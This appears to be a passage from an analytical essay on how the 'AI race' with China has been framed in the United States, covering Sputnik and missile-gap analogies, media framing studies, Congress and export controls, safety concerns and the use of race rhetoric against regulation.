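Within months, Americans had reversed the comparison and were describing China's plan as a Sputnik moment for the United States. Lis Siegel, who studies AI in US–China relations at the University of Oxford, argued on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that American coverage of the plan did much to turn AI from a growing technical field into a central issue in the rivalry, when relations were already worsening over trade.

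The comparison with Sputnik is weak because Sputnik was a working satellite that anyone with a radio could hear, while the Chinese plan mostly described what the government hoped to achieve by 2020, 2025 and 2030. Some Americans treated those hopes as forecasts. At a conference in November 2017, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and the chairman of a Pentagon advisory board, repeated the plan's timetable, saying China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

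Siegel described the document as a "dreamy shopping list" from a country that saw itself as an underdog, with little detail about how to carry it out. Much of the work fell to local governments, which were competing with one another for central money and favour more than with the United States. Translation added to the confusion. Chinese has no articles, so China's hope to become "a" leading AI centre can turn into an intention to become "the" leading centre. Siegel also cited Carson Elmgren's argument that readers had misread a term for general-purpose models as meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any task.

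These are good reasons not to read the plan as a report on Chinese capabilities in 2017, but weaker reasons to dismiss its ambition. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14 months.

In July 2019 Politico asked whether a Chinese breakthrough in AI would soon bring "another Sputnik moment". The Intercept attacked the article that week, pointing out that Sputnik had not surprised the people in charge, and that the Cold War's main technical achievement was an arsenal of nuclear missiles, which the happier story of NASA and the moon landing leaves out. It also objected to the demand for speed, arguing that software that classifies and predicts people's behaviour needs careful study before it is widely used.

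The Politico article also brought weak evidence about spending into the comparison. Kania told its reporters that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, and that American government investment was lower "by an order of magnitude". Tianjin's figure was a fundraising target, not annual spending. By contrast, American scientists could check Sputnik's weight and orbit themselves.

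The phrase returned in January 2025, when the American investor Marc Andreessen called the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment".

### The missile gap

The missile gap began as a forecast that turned out to be wrong. In 1957 American intelligence had no photographs of operational Soviet ICBM bases, so analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build if the country's leaders made them a priority. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged high estimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

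| US intelligence estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 some time in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

Newspapers printed even higher numbers. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that in 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States would have 70.

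John F. Kennedy raised the missile gap in the Senate in 1958 and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. The issue suited his campaign because his opponent, Richard Nixon, was Eisenhower's vice president. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, but he would not publish that evidence. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the missile gap could have mattered, but nobody can show that it decided the election.

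American spy satellites settled the question. The first successful one returned its film in August 1960, and later flights covered most of the places where analysts expected to find missiles but found very few. The R-7 was huge, slow to fuel and hard to hide, so Soviet leaders had built only a handful while they waited for a better design. In September 1961 the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, and a month later the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was ahead.

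Even the September figure was probably too high. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner of the period, who recalled that the United States had about forty operational ICBMs and that "the numbers were ten to one in our favor". That implies about four Soviet missiles, compared with the 500 described as possible in the 1958 estimate. Army and Navy analysts had argued for lower figures, but policymakers gave more weight to the Air Force, which also ran the American ICBM programme.

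The Bulletin argues that the false alarm hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack, and that better intelligence could have delayed them. This is plausible for the rush of the late 1950s, but Kennedy's government built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew the gap was imaginary. Exaggerated estimates helped start the build-up, while rivalry between the services, pressure from Congress and real fear of the Soviet Union kept it going.

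### Whether alarm about AI repeated the mistake

Several writers saw the same pattern in American fears about Chinese technology. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general worries that the Soviets will have more mine shafts to shelter in after a nuclear war. The commentary lists newer supposed gaps with China in hypersonic missiles, microelectronics and AI. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made the argument directly in Foreign Affairs in 2023, writing that Americans "have a history of overestimating the technological prowess of their competitors" (quoted in He and Heeks, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*). They cited the missile gap and the earlier "bomber gap", a similar overestimate of Soviet long-range aircraft.

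John Shanahan, who had directed both Project Maven and the JAIC, gave a related warning in December 2023, after he retired. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (Shanahan, 2023), he told a Senate forum that exaggerated claims about AI, and uncertainty about other countries' military progress, were "fueling a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". Leaders in both countries believed the other side was rapidly developing AI-enabled weapons. He feared each would rush untested and possibly unsafe systems into use to keep up. He wanted the two countries to hold talks that included defence officials with practical experience of AI.

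Shanahan rejected the claim that the United States had already "lost" to China, because the PLA faced similar difficulties in moving from small AI projects to widespread use. But he said that the country must not slow down, and he asked for a substantial increase in military AI funding. He did not mention the missile gap, but one of his proposals addresses the weakness that produced it. He wanted the intelligence agencies to maintain detailed comparisons of AI in the United States, China and Russia, covering money, organisation and plans for using the technology in war.

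The closest parallel to the missile gap in the 2010s is the Air Force's forecast that China would spend at least $70 billion on AI by 2020. In both cases, Air Force officials supplied alarming forecasts that assumed very rapid growth, and commentators repeated the numbers without their qualifications.

Estimates of Soviet missiles came from formal assessments that the intelligence agencies argued over for years, while the $70 billion AI figure came from a general's remarks at a breakfast. The missile estimates measured the relevant quantity but were inaccurate. Most of the error with the AI figure came later, when other people treated a national total as government or military spending.

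AI also has no equivalent of the satellite photographs of 1961, which let analysts see whether a Soviet railway line led to a launch site. Analysts cannot photograph an algorithm, so nobody has been able to disprove fears about Chinese military AI in the way that the missile gap was disproved. The available evidence shows only that the most alarming figures had little evidence to support them.

### The reply that Chinese growth was real

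Critics of the analogy answered that China was a stronger rival than the Soviet Union had been. CNAS (2019) argued that the Soviet Union never matched American technology overall, while China's technological capabilities were growing as fast as its economy. It wanted American planners to seriously consider that their forces might soon lose their technical superiority.

The public record supports part of this reply. China's military spending, especially on equipment, did rise over the decade, and the evidence for that rise did not depend on guesses about what Chinese factories could produce later.

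American officials also made the opposite error of underestimating a rival. In November 2021 Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategy, told The Washington Times (2021) that China's military kept exceeding American projections, and that no other country in recent history had done so this consistently. The best example of this is China's nuclear stockpile, which the Pentagon put in the low 200s in 2020 and expected to at least double within ten years. By 2024 its estimate had passed 600. Private researchers had also found about 300 new missile silos in commercial satellite pictures, so the evidence for this growth did not come from secret intelligence alone.

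Hinote had an institutional interest in the subject, as Air Force officials had in the 1950s. But Cold War history also gives his view some support. After the missile gap proved false in 1961, US intelligence repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build in the later 1960s, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. Analysts who remember only the earlier error may discount the next warning too heavily.

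None of this shows how far China had got with military AI, since a country can build silos and warships quickly and still struggle to train software on battlefield data. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined what Chinese defence experts had written about China's progress. He and Heeks report that most of those experts saw serious obstacles and expected the United States to keep its lead in military AI. Even allowing for the experts' funding motive for such complaints, their views are hard to reconcile with the idea that China had already moved ahead. The missile gap comparison is therefore a better reason to doubt claims of Chinese superiority in AI than to doubt China's wider military growth.

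### The "AI Cold War"

Some writers extended the comparison from single episodes to the whole Cold War. He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer, which warned against such a conflict. Thompson and Bremmer wrote that by that summer American media were full of talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI. The phrase "AI cold war" spread slowly among scholars. In an earlier working paper, Heeks and He (2024) found 12 sources that used it in 2019 and 24 in 2023.

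He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications, along with reports from government bodies and think tanks. They distinguish "AI cold war" and "AI arms race" from milder terms such as "AI competition". The stronger phrases present the other country as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures, a process international relations scholars call securitisation. "Cold war" also suggests military ways of thinking and invites comparison with the Soviet rivalry.

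Some of those parallels are sound. In both periods, two large powers with opposing political systems regarded each other as their main rival, and each thought technology would affect its prestige as well as its military strength. American officials also returned to technology controls like those of the Cold War, when the United States and its allies jointly restricted sales of advanced equipment to communist countries. Congress strengthened export controls in 2018, the Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and in 2022 the department limited exports of advanced AI chips to China.

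Trade in goods between the United States and China came to about $660 billion in 2018, while American trade with the Soviet Union never exceeded a few billion dollars a year, so the Soviet Union had little American business to lose. Controls on chips, by contrast, hurt American companies that had been selling to China and gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips.

Researchers in the two countries also worked together far more than Soviet and American weapons scientists ever did. Stanford University's AI Index found that the United States and China produced more joint AI papers between 2010 and 2021 than any other pair of countries. Studies in He and Heeks' review suggest that breaking these links reduces both countries' research output. They also describe fear among Chinese-American scientists during the China Initiative, a series of US government investigations into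 economic espionage that critics said involved racial profiling. Defenders of tighter rules reply that some joint work could help the PLA, which is a reasonable concern given military-civil fusion.

The role of private firms is the third big difference. Governments commissioned the rockets of the 1950s and were almost the only customers for them, but AI companies sold mainly to civilians and often operated in both countries. This gives some of them an interest in how people describe the competition. Critics in He and Heeks' review argue that American technology companies used the threat from China to resist regulation and seek government money. Their most frequent example is Schmidt, who warned about China's progress while also pursuing investments and contacts in its AI industry. A commercial motive does not make a warning false, and some of the same critics accept that there are genuine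 security concerns behind the warnings.

Another group of critics argues that the phrase exaggerates China's capabilities. In one set of figures in the review, the United States has 61 notable machine learning models and China has 15. An index of governments' readiness for AI ranked the United States first and China 23rd in 2024. DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier within weeks of that ranking, which suggests that the index was a poor guide to what Chinese companies could build. The model count is better evidence of an American lead, though it gives minor and major systems equal weight.

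He and Heeks also collect warnings about the effects of this language. Jinghan Zeng, who studies Chinese AI policy, argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public, and that American and Chinese rhetoric reinforce each other. China's government officially rejects talk of a "new cold war" and accuses Washington of a "cold war mentality", but repeating the phrase probably helps keep it in use. Other writers fear that two hostile blocs would find it harder to agree on rules for military AI, or that smaller countries would have to choose a side.

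The idea of two blocs already fits AI badly. In the data that He and Heeks cite, the European Union had about as many AI-related company patents as China. South Korea has set out to develop its own chips, models and cloud services, and Southeast Asian countries have avoided a clear choice between American and Chinese suppliers. Many countries also refused to join either side during the Cold War, so this is partly an objection to a simplified memory of that period.

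Heeks and He discuss a proposal by the political scientist Jose Marichal, who drew on a book by Verity Harding, to compare AI with the space race instead of the nuclear arms race. Marichal argues that space exploration combined competition with cooperation, as in the International Space Station. But construction of the station began in 1998, seven years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Cooperation was more limited during the race itself, though the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, while they were still competing to land on the moon.

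## How common the race language was and what policy it influenced

Media researchers use the term "competition frame" for descriptions of AI as a contest that a country can lose, such as an arms race, a Sputnik moment or a cold war. A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasises some parts of it and leaves out others. CSET's *Mainframes* (Imbrie, Dunham and colleagues, 2020) applies the competition frame label to any text that presents AI development as a contest between states or firms. Its definition covers military contests, comparisons with the Cold War and rivalry over resources, such as a "battle for talent".

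People use race language to explain events or motivate action, and some cite it to criticise it. A news agency uses it to explain when it reports that two companies are competing for AI engineers. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, was trying to motivate action when he said in a 2019 debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Pascal and Hwang opened their article with Yang's remark to criticise the race framing.

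### Two counts of news articles

*Mainframes* covered more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the American defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. The number of articles using the competition frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Explanation was the most common purpose for using the frame, while motivation and criticism became more frequent, especially in Defense One, which publishes opinion pieces as well as news.

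Americans who used the race frame to motivate action came mostly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The foreign governments most often linked to this use were those of France and Russia. China's government does not appear in this finding, but the finding is based on English-language articles, which would leave out most of what Chinese officials say at home.

Three outlets are a small sample for drawing conclusions about the media. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US sources, published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others: fear of autonomous weapons ("Killer Robots"), fear of mass unemployment ("World Without Work") and hopes of great wealth ("Economic Gold Rush").

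| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but only about one AI article in 75 used it. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four. Many were plain financial reports or company announcements.

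In this larger collection too, the share of AI articles using the race frame peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. But 43% of all the uses came in 2020. The share that year was 1.3%, compared with about 1.4% across the eight earlier years, which implies that roughly 56,000 of the AI articles also date from 2020. The number of uses grew because more was written about AI and because some outlets entered the collection only in 2020.

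The same caution applies to a widely repeated observation. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a 2018 review essay by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding in Foreign Affairs, reported that Google found fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018. The phrase had clearly become familiar, but these totals do not show that it made up a larger share of the discussion of AI.

The 2015 peak came two years before China published its national AI plan, so the plan cannot explain it. Imbrie and colleagues do not offer an explanation. One possibility is that year's campaign against autonomous weapons, including the open letter in which researchers warned against starting a global AI arms race. A keyword search counts such a warning as a use of the competition frame, even though it is meant to prevent a race.

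Imbrie and colleagues also suggest that general news outlets "converged" on the competition frame after specialist foreign policy publications popularized it. The evidence for this is thin, because the frame's share peaked in 2015 in both collections and 1.3% of articles is a low level for convergence.

### What the keyword search missed

The search for the competition frame matched "AI" or "artificial intelligence" within 20 characters of words such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "superiority", so it would find "AI arms race" but miss "an arms race between Washington and Beijing over AI". Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles and found six uses of a frame that the search had missed. They describe this number as small, but it is 2.4% of the sample, close to the 2.6% of articles in which the search found any of the four frames. The true total could therefore be about twice the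 published one, though a sample of 250 is too small to be sure.

The collection also lacked The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, which both cover China and defence extensively. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) instead presents a text classification system to detect the same kind of language automatically. A classifier can consider more than the distance between two words, but people must still decide which examples count.

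Much of the competition the search found was between companies. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned in the competition articles, compared with 17% for US government bodies and 1.4% for foreign governments. Google was mentioned most often. Three press release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses and four investment publications supplied 293, together 47% of the total. Company announcements about software that helps customers beat their competitors have little to do with the Chinese military.

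Press releases also lower the average. The New York Times published about 3% of the AI articles and used the frame 105 times, a rate of about 2.8%, roughly twice the 1.3% rate for the whole collection. Neither CSET study shows how often the frame referred specifically to the United States and China.

### Whether Congress took the language from the public

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, defined the competition frame more narrowly, as concern that the United States might lose an AI contest to China, with damage to its economy and security. He compared it with an innovation frame and an ethics frame. His data, from January 2017 to December 2019, consist of public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, messages about AI by members of Congress, and New York Times articles. A message counted towards each frame for which it contained at least one keyword.

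| Source | AI messages or articles | Competition | Innovation | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 3.9% | 18.9% | 5.0% |
| Congressional tweets | 1,477 | 12.7% | 28.2% | 28.0% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 68.5% | 89.6% | 67.9% |

Schiff found competition in 69% of New York Times articles about AI, while the CSET search implies about 3%. The years differ, but most of the gap must come from the method. Schiff counted an article if a keyword appeared anywhere in it, and a long article about AI can easily mention China or security in passing. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how prominent the frame was, but they are more useful for tracking changes within one source.

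Race language was one of several ways members of Congress were starting to talk about AI. The share of their AI tweets about competition rose from almost zero in early 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019, while the share about ethics rose from almost zero to about half.

Schiff then tested whether one group's attention moved with another's, using time series models that account for the tendency of busy weeks to follow busy weeks. When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, congressional tweeting about AI was 22% above its usual level in the same week. The increase was 20% for innovation and under 4% for competition, the latter indistinguishable from chance. New York Times coverage had an equally weak relationship with Congress's competition tweets. A second model, which looked for effects over the following two weeks, also found no public influence on Congress's tweets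 about competition.

Schiff suggests that members of Congress may have looked to military and foreign policy experts instead. That fits the CSET finding about who used the frame to motivate, but he could not test it because his models did not include experts. Congress also sent only 187 tweets about competition in three years, so the study could easily have missed a modest influence. It still weakens the common account that alarming headlines frightened the public, who then pushed Congress.

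### From language to decisions

Race language could have led officials to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, helped them justify decisions they already had other reasons to make, or been common at the time without affecting policy. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because rivalry with China was real, and officials might have acted on it whatever they called it.

An early example is the Senate testimony that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his warning that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A news photographer also captured his notes. The AI Now Institute, a research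 group critical of large technology companies, quotes their prepared answer on breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

Congress had passed no general privacy law before the hearing and passed none afterwards. Its inaction had many causes older than Zuckerberg's argument.

Four months later, on 13 August 2018, President Trump signed a defence authorisation act that contained two measures relevant to AI competition. One created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Eric Schmidt later chaired. Congress asked it to study how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage" in AI, along with foreign investment, ethics and the law of armed conflict. Competition was probably a cause of this measure, since it was much of what Congress wanted the commission to examine. But creating a commission was a small step that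 did not commit Congress to any further action.

The commission's interim report of November 2019 said that "global leadership in AI technology is a national security priority". It called for more research funding, faster adoption of AI by national security agencies, better protection of American technology and cooperation with allies. It also argued that ethics and strategic needs were compatible. These conclusions are weak evidence that a race was under way, because Schmidt had been predicting Chinese dominance in AI since 2017, before the commission existed.

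The commission influenced policy mainly after the decade ended. Its final report, in 2021, urged a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer, drawing on reporting by Wired, traces those controls partly to officials with links to CSET, including Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission. So CSET measured race language while people linked to it were helping to make policy on the competition. The commission's chairman and director went on to found a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. This is the clearest case of race language influencing policy, and the influence came more from a small group of people and specific recommendations than from headlines.

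The other measure in the August 2018 act was the Export Control Reform Act, which required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. The race argument for such controls was already circulating in the Pentagon, where a 2017 report warned that by allowing China access to the same technologies at the same time, "we may even be facilitating China's technological superiority".

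Fear of China probably explains the law's section on emerging technologies, but not the whole law. The previous export control statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept its rules in force through emergency powers ever since, so Congress had a long-standing reason to replace it. The law had little immediate effect on AI. In November 2018 the Commerce Department listed AI among 14 kinds of technology it might control, but its first new restriction on AI software, for analysing satellite images, came only in January 2020.

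In February 2019 the Trump administration published two AI strategies on consecutive days. The executive order on the American AI Initiative opened with the claim that "continued American leadership in AI is of paramount importance" to the country's economy and security. The order did not name China, though it referred to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Most of its instructions concerned research priorities, access to government data, technical standards and training, and it provided no new money. Schiff cites the initiative as an example of the innovation frame.

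The order's competitive language was also fairly standard. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared the AI strategies of the United States, China, France and Germany and found that appeals to international competition were a common rhetorical device. The White House had published a plan for AI research in 2016, before China's national plan, so the United States did not need a Chinese strategy to prompt its own, and the race argument served mainly as justification.

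The public summary of the Pentagon's strategy was more direct, naming China and Russia and warning that their military investments in AI "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". By then the Pentagon had created Project Maven and the JAIC, and it had been worrying about a shrinking lead since Hagel's speech in 2014. Competition was a genuine reason for the strategy, but it was an older military judgement that did not depend on the popularity of the phrase "arms race". Later in 2019 the new defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions to try to persuade technology companies, whose help the Pentagon needed, to work with the armed forces.

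The Pentagon's AI budget request fell to about $800 million for fiscal 2021, even though race language was already common by then. Transformer reports that the request reached $1.8 billion by 2024. The delay suggests that race language did not drive budgets directly.

Belief in an AI race can make officials feel that they must act, but they have since used the same argument to support opposite policies. The Biden administration sought to win the race by denying China advanced chips. David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser under Trump in 2025, argued that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than Chinese ones.

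### Safety and cooperation

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is the best-known warning against race language. It distinguishes the risks of talking about a race from the risks of actually having one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. If people believe that the winner will gain a lasting advantage, they may see time spent on testing as helping the other side. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's plans and companies' competition for scarce talent.

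*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also argues that a race reduces the chance of precautions and dialogue, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". This leaves open how much harm comes from the race language itself. If two companies are already rushing to release a product, describing their rivalry more mildly may change very little.

Calling the competition a race could do harm by starting one. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. This is plausible, since PLA strategists followed American military thinking closely. But the subject they are known to have studied in the 2010s was the Third Offset, an actual programme. Nobody has shown that American headlines changed their plans.

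Better evidence for the safety concern comes from the 2020s. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning a poor match between what an AI system does and what people want. Hegseth was openly accepting the trade-off of safety for speed that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. His statement does not prove that race language made him less careful.

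The evidence on how race language affected cooperation is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. Yet in 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, so years of race language had not ruled them out.

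### Zero-sum thinking

Zwetsloot and colleagues thought that talk of an arms race encouraged people to see AI as a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and that exaggerating China's strengths made this worse. Their example was Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, which warned against zero-sum thinking in its last chapter but got most of its attention for predicting that China would match or overtake the United States.

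Zwetsloot and colleagues disputed that prediction. Lee called China the "Saudi Arabia of data", but data is less interchangeable than oil. Records of what Chinese consumers buy can help a company sell to them but are of little use for most military tasks. Other analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as a strength, but Zwetsloot and colleagues found that it had invested only $12 billion since 2014. Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

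They argued that a Cold War mindset could lead the United States to field accident-prone weapons or spread dangerous technology by mistake. They still wanted the country to fund basic research and act against illicit technology transfer. They objected to acting on fear and guesswork, and the inflated figures for Chinese AI spending show that this was a reasonable worry. Brookings added that Americans were not solely responsible, since public statements and national plans from both governments had reinforced the zero-sum view. The debate was still going in June 2026, when the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* collected essays against the idea that AI is a two-country contest.

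### Use against regulation

The AI Now Institute argues that technology companies and their allies used the supposed race to resist antitrust, privacy and AI laws. Its *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* lists public statements from 2017 onward. In May 2019, for example, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, answered calls to break up American technology companies by saying that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up". In 2021, twelve former security officials warned that new antitrust laws would help China. Journalists then found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies.

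AI Now also disputes the argument's premise that China left its companies unregulated, noting that the country adopted data protection laws and took antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent.

There is clear evidence that companies made the argument, but weaker evidence on whether it worked, because the timeline collects statements without testing their effect on votes. The argument sometimes failed. In his July 2021 executive order on competition, Biden rejected it outright and said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

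The industry was also divided. Dean Garfield, head of a technology trade group, told Politico in 2018 that fears of a Chinese lead were "grounded in hysteria". Firms that sold to China had reason to play down the rivalry, while those seeking defence contracts had reason to stress it. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence. He reportedly also said that his company needed billions in government funding, and one official later concluded that he had been making a sales pitch.

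### Racial content

McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (Big Data & Society, 2024) argues that much American talk of an AI race with China is also racial. It says this talk presents the competition as a clash between two irreconcilable civilisations and revives the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of domination by East Asians. In March 2019, for instance, Craig Smith, a journalist who hosted a podcast for the national security commission, attributed China's supposed advantage in AI partly to Confucian culture.

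McInerney compares this with American alarm about Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982 two men connected with the car industry in Detroit beat Vincent Chin to death. They blamed Japan for lost jobs, but Chin was Chinese American. The article's closest modern parallel is the China Initiative, the espionage investigations the Justice Department began in 2018. MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

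McInerney collected articles through daily news alerts and chose the relevant ones to analyse closely. This method can show that racial themes exist in the coverage and how they work, but not how common they are. It also does not establish that talk about AI led to the China Initiative, which grew out of wider concern about trade secrets and spying. The article's most useful distinction is between the Chinese state and people of Chinese descent. A government can criticise the PLA's plans without treating a graduate student as part of them, but some American politicians did not make this distinction.

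### The case for the language

Defenders of race language can reply that it drew attention to real programmes, because many more Americans would read an article about an arms race than would read procurement notices or Chinese military journals. The PLA was buying intelligent drones, target-recognition software and tools for electronic warfare, and its leaders wrote openly about using AI against a stronger opponent. The Conversation described a broad Chinese effort to exploit weaknesses in American military equipment, although it judged that Beijing had no coherent strategic framework for AI and that the United States still led in innovation.

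Elsa Kania pointed out in Defense One (2018) that China was pursuing plans to lead in AI, including new educational programmes, while the United States had not yet produced its own strategy. Ten months later, the United States had two AI strategies.

Some critics of the race narrative have overstated their case. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a later argument by Ó hÉigeartaigh that the idea of a US–China race for global dominance began as "a fiction". His argument is strong for artificial general intelligence, which Chinese government plans have treated cautiously, but it does not apply to the PLA's work on military AI, which its own purchasing records document.

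Still, people could draw attention to these programmes without calling them a race. Kania did as much as anyone to inform Americans about the PLA's plans for AI, while arguing that "arms race" was a poor description. Race language may even have drawn attention to the wrong things. *Mainframes* warns that it hides which uses of AI deserve priority, and Washington put more effort into repeating a $70 billion total than into asking which Chinese systems could threaten American forces.

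Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl took a similar position in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They considered China's government a real threat and called vigilance critical, but warned against what Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that is "poorly matched" to a country's security situation. Avoiding that mistake in military AI would mean asking what a particular Chinese system can do, whether it works and what would counter it before deciding how much to spend.
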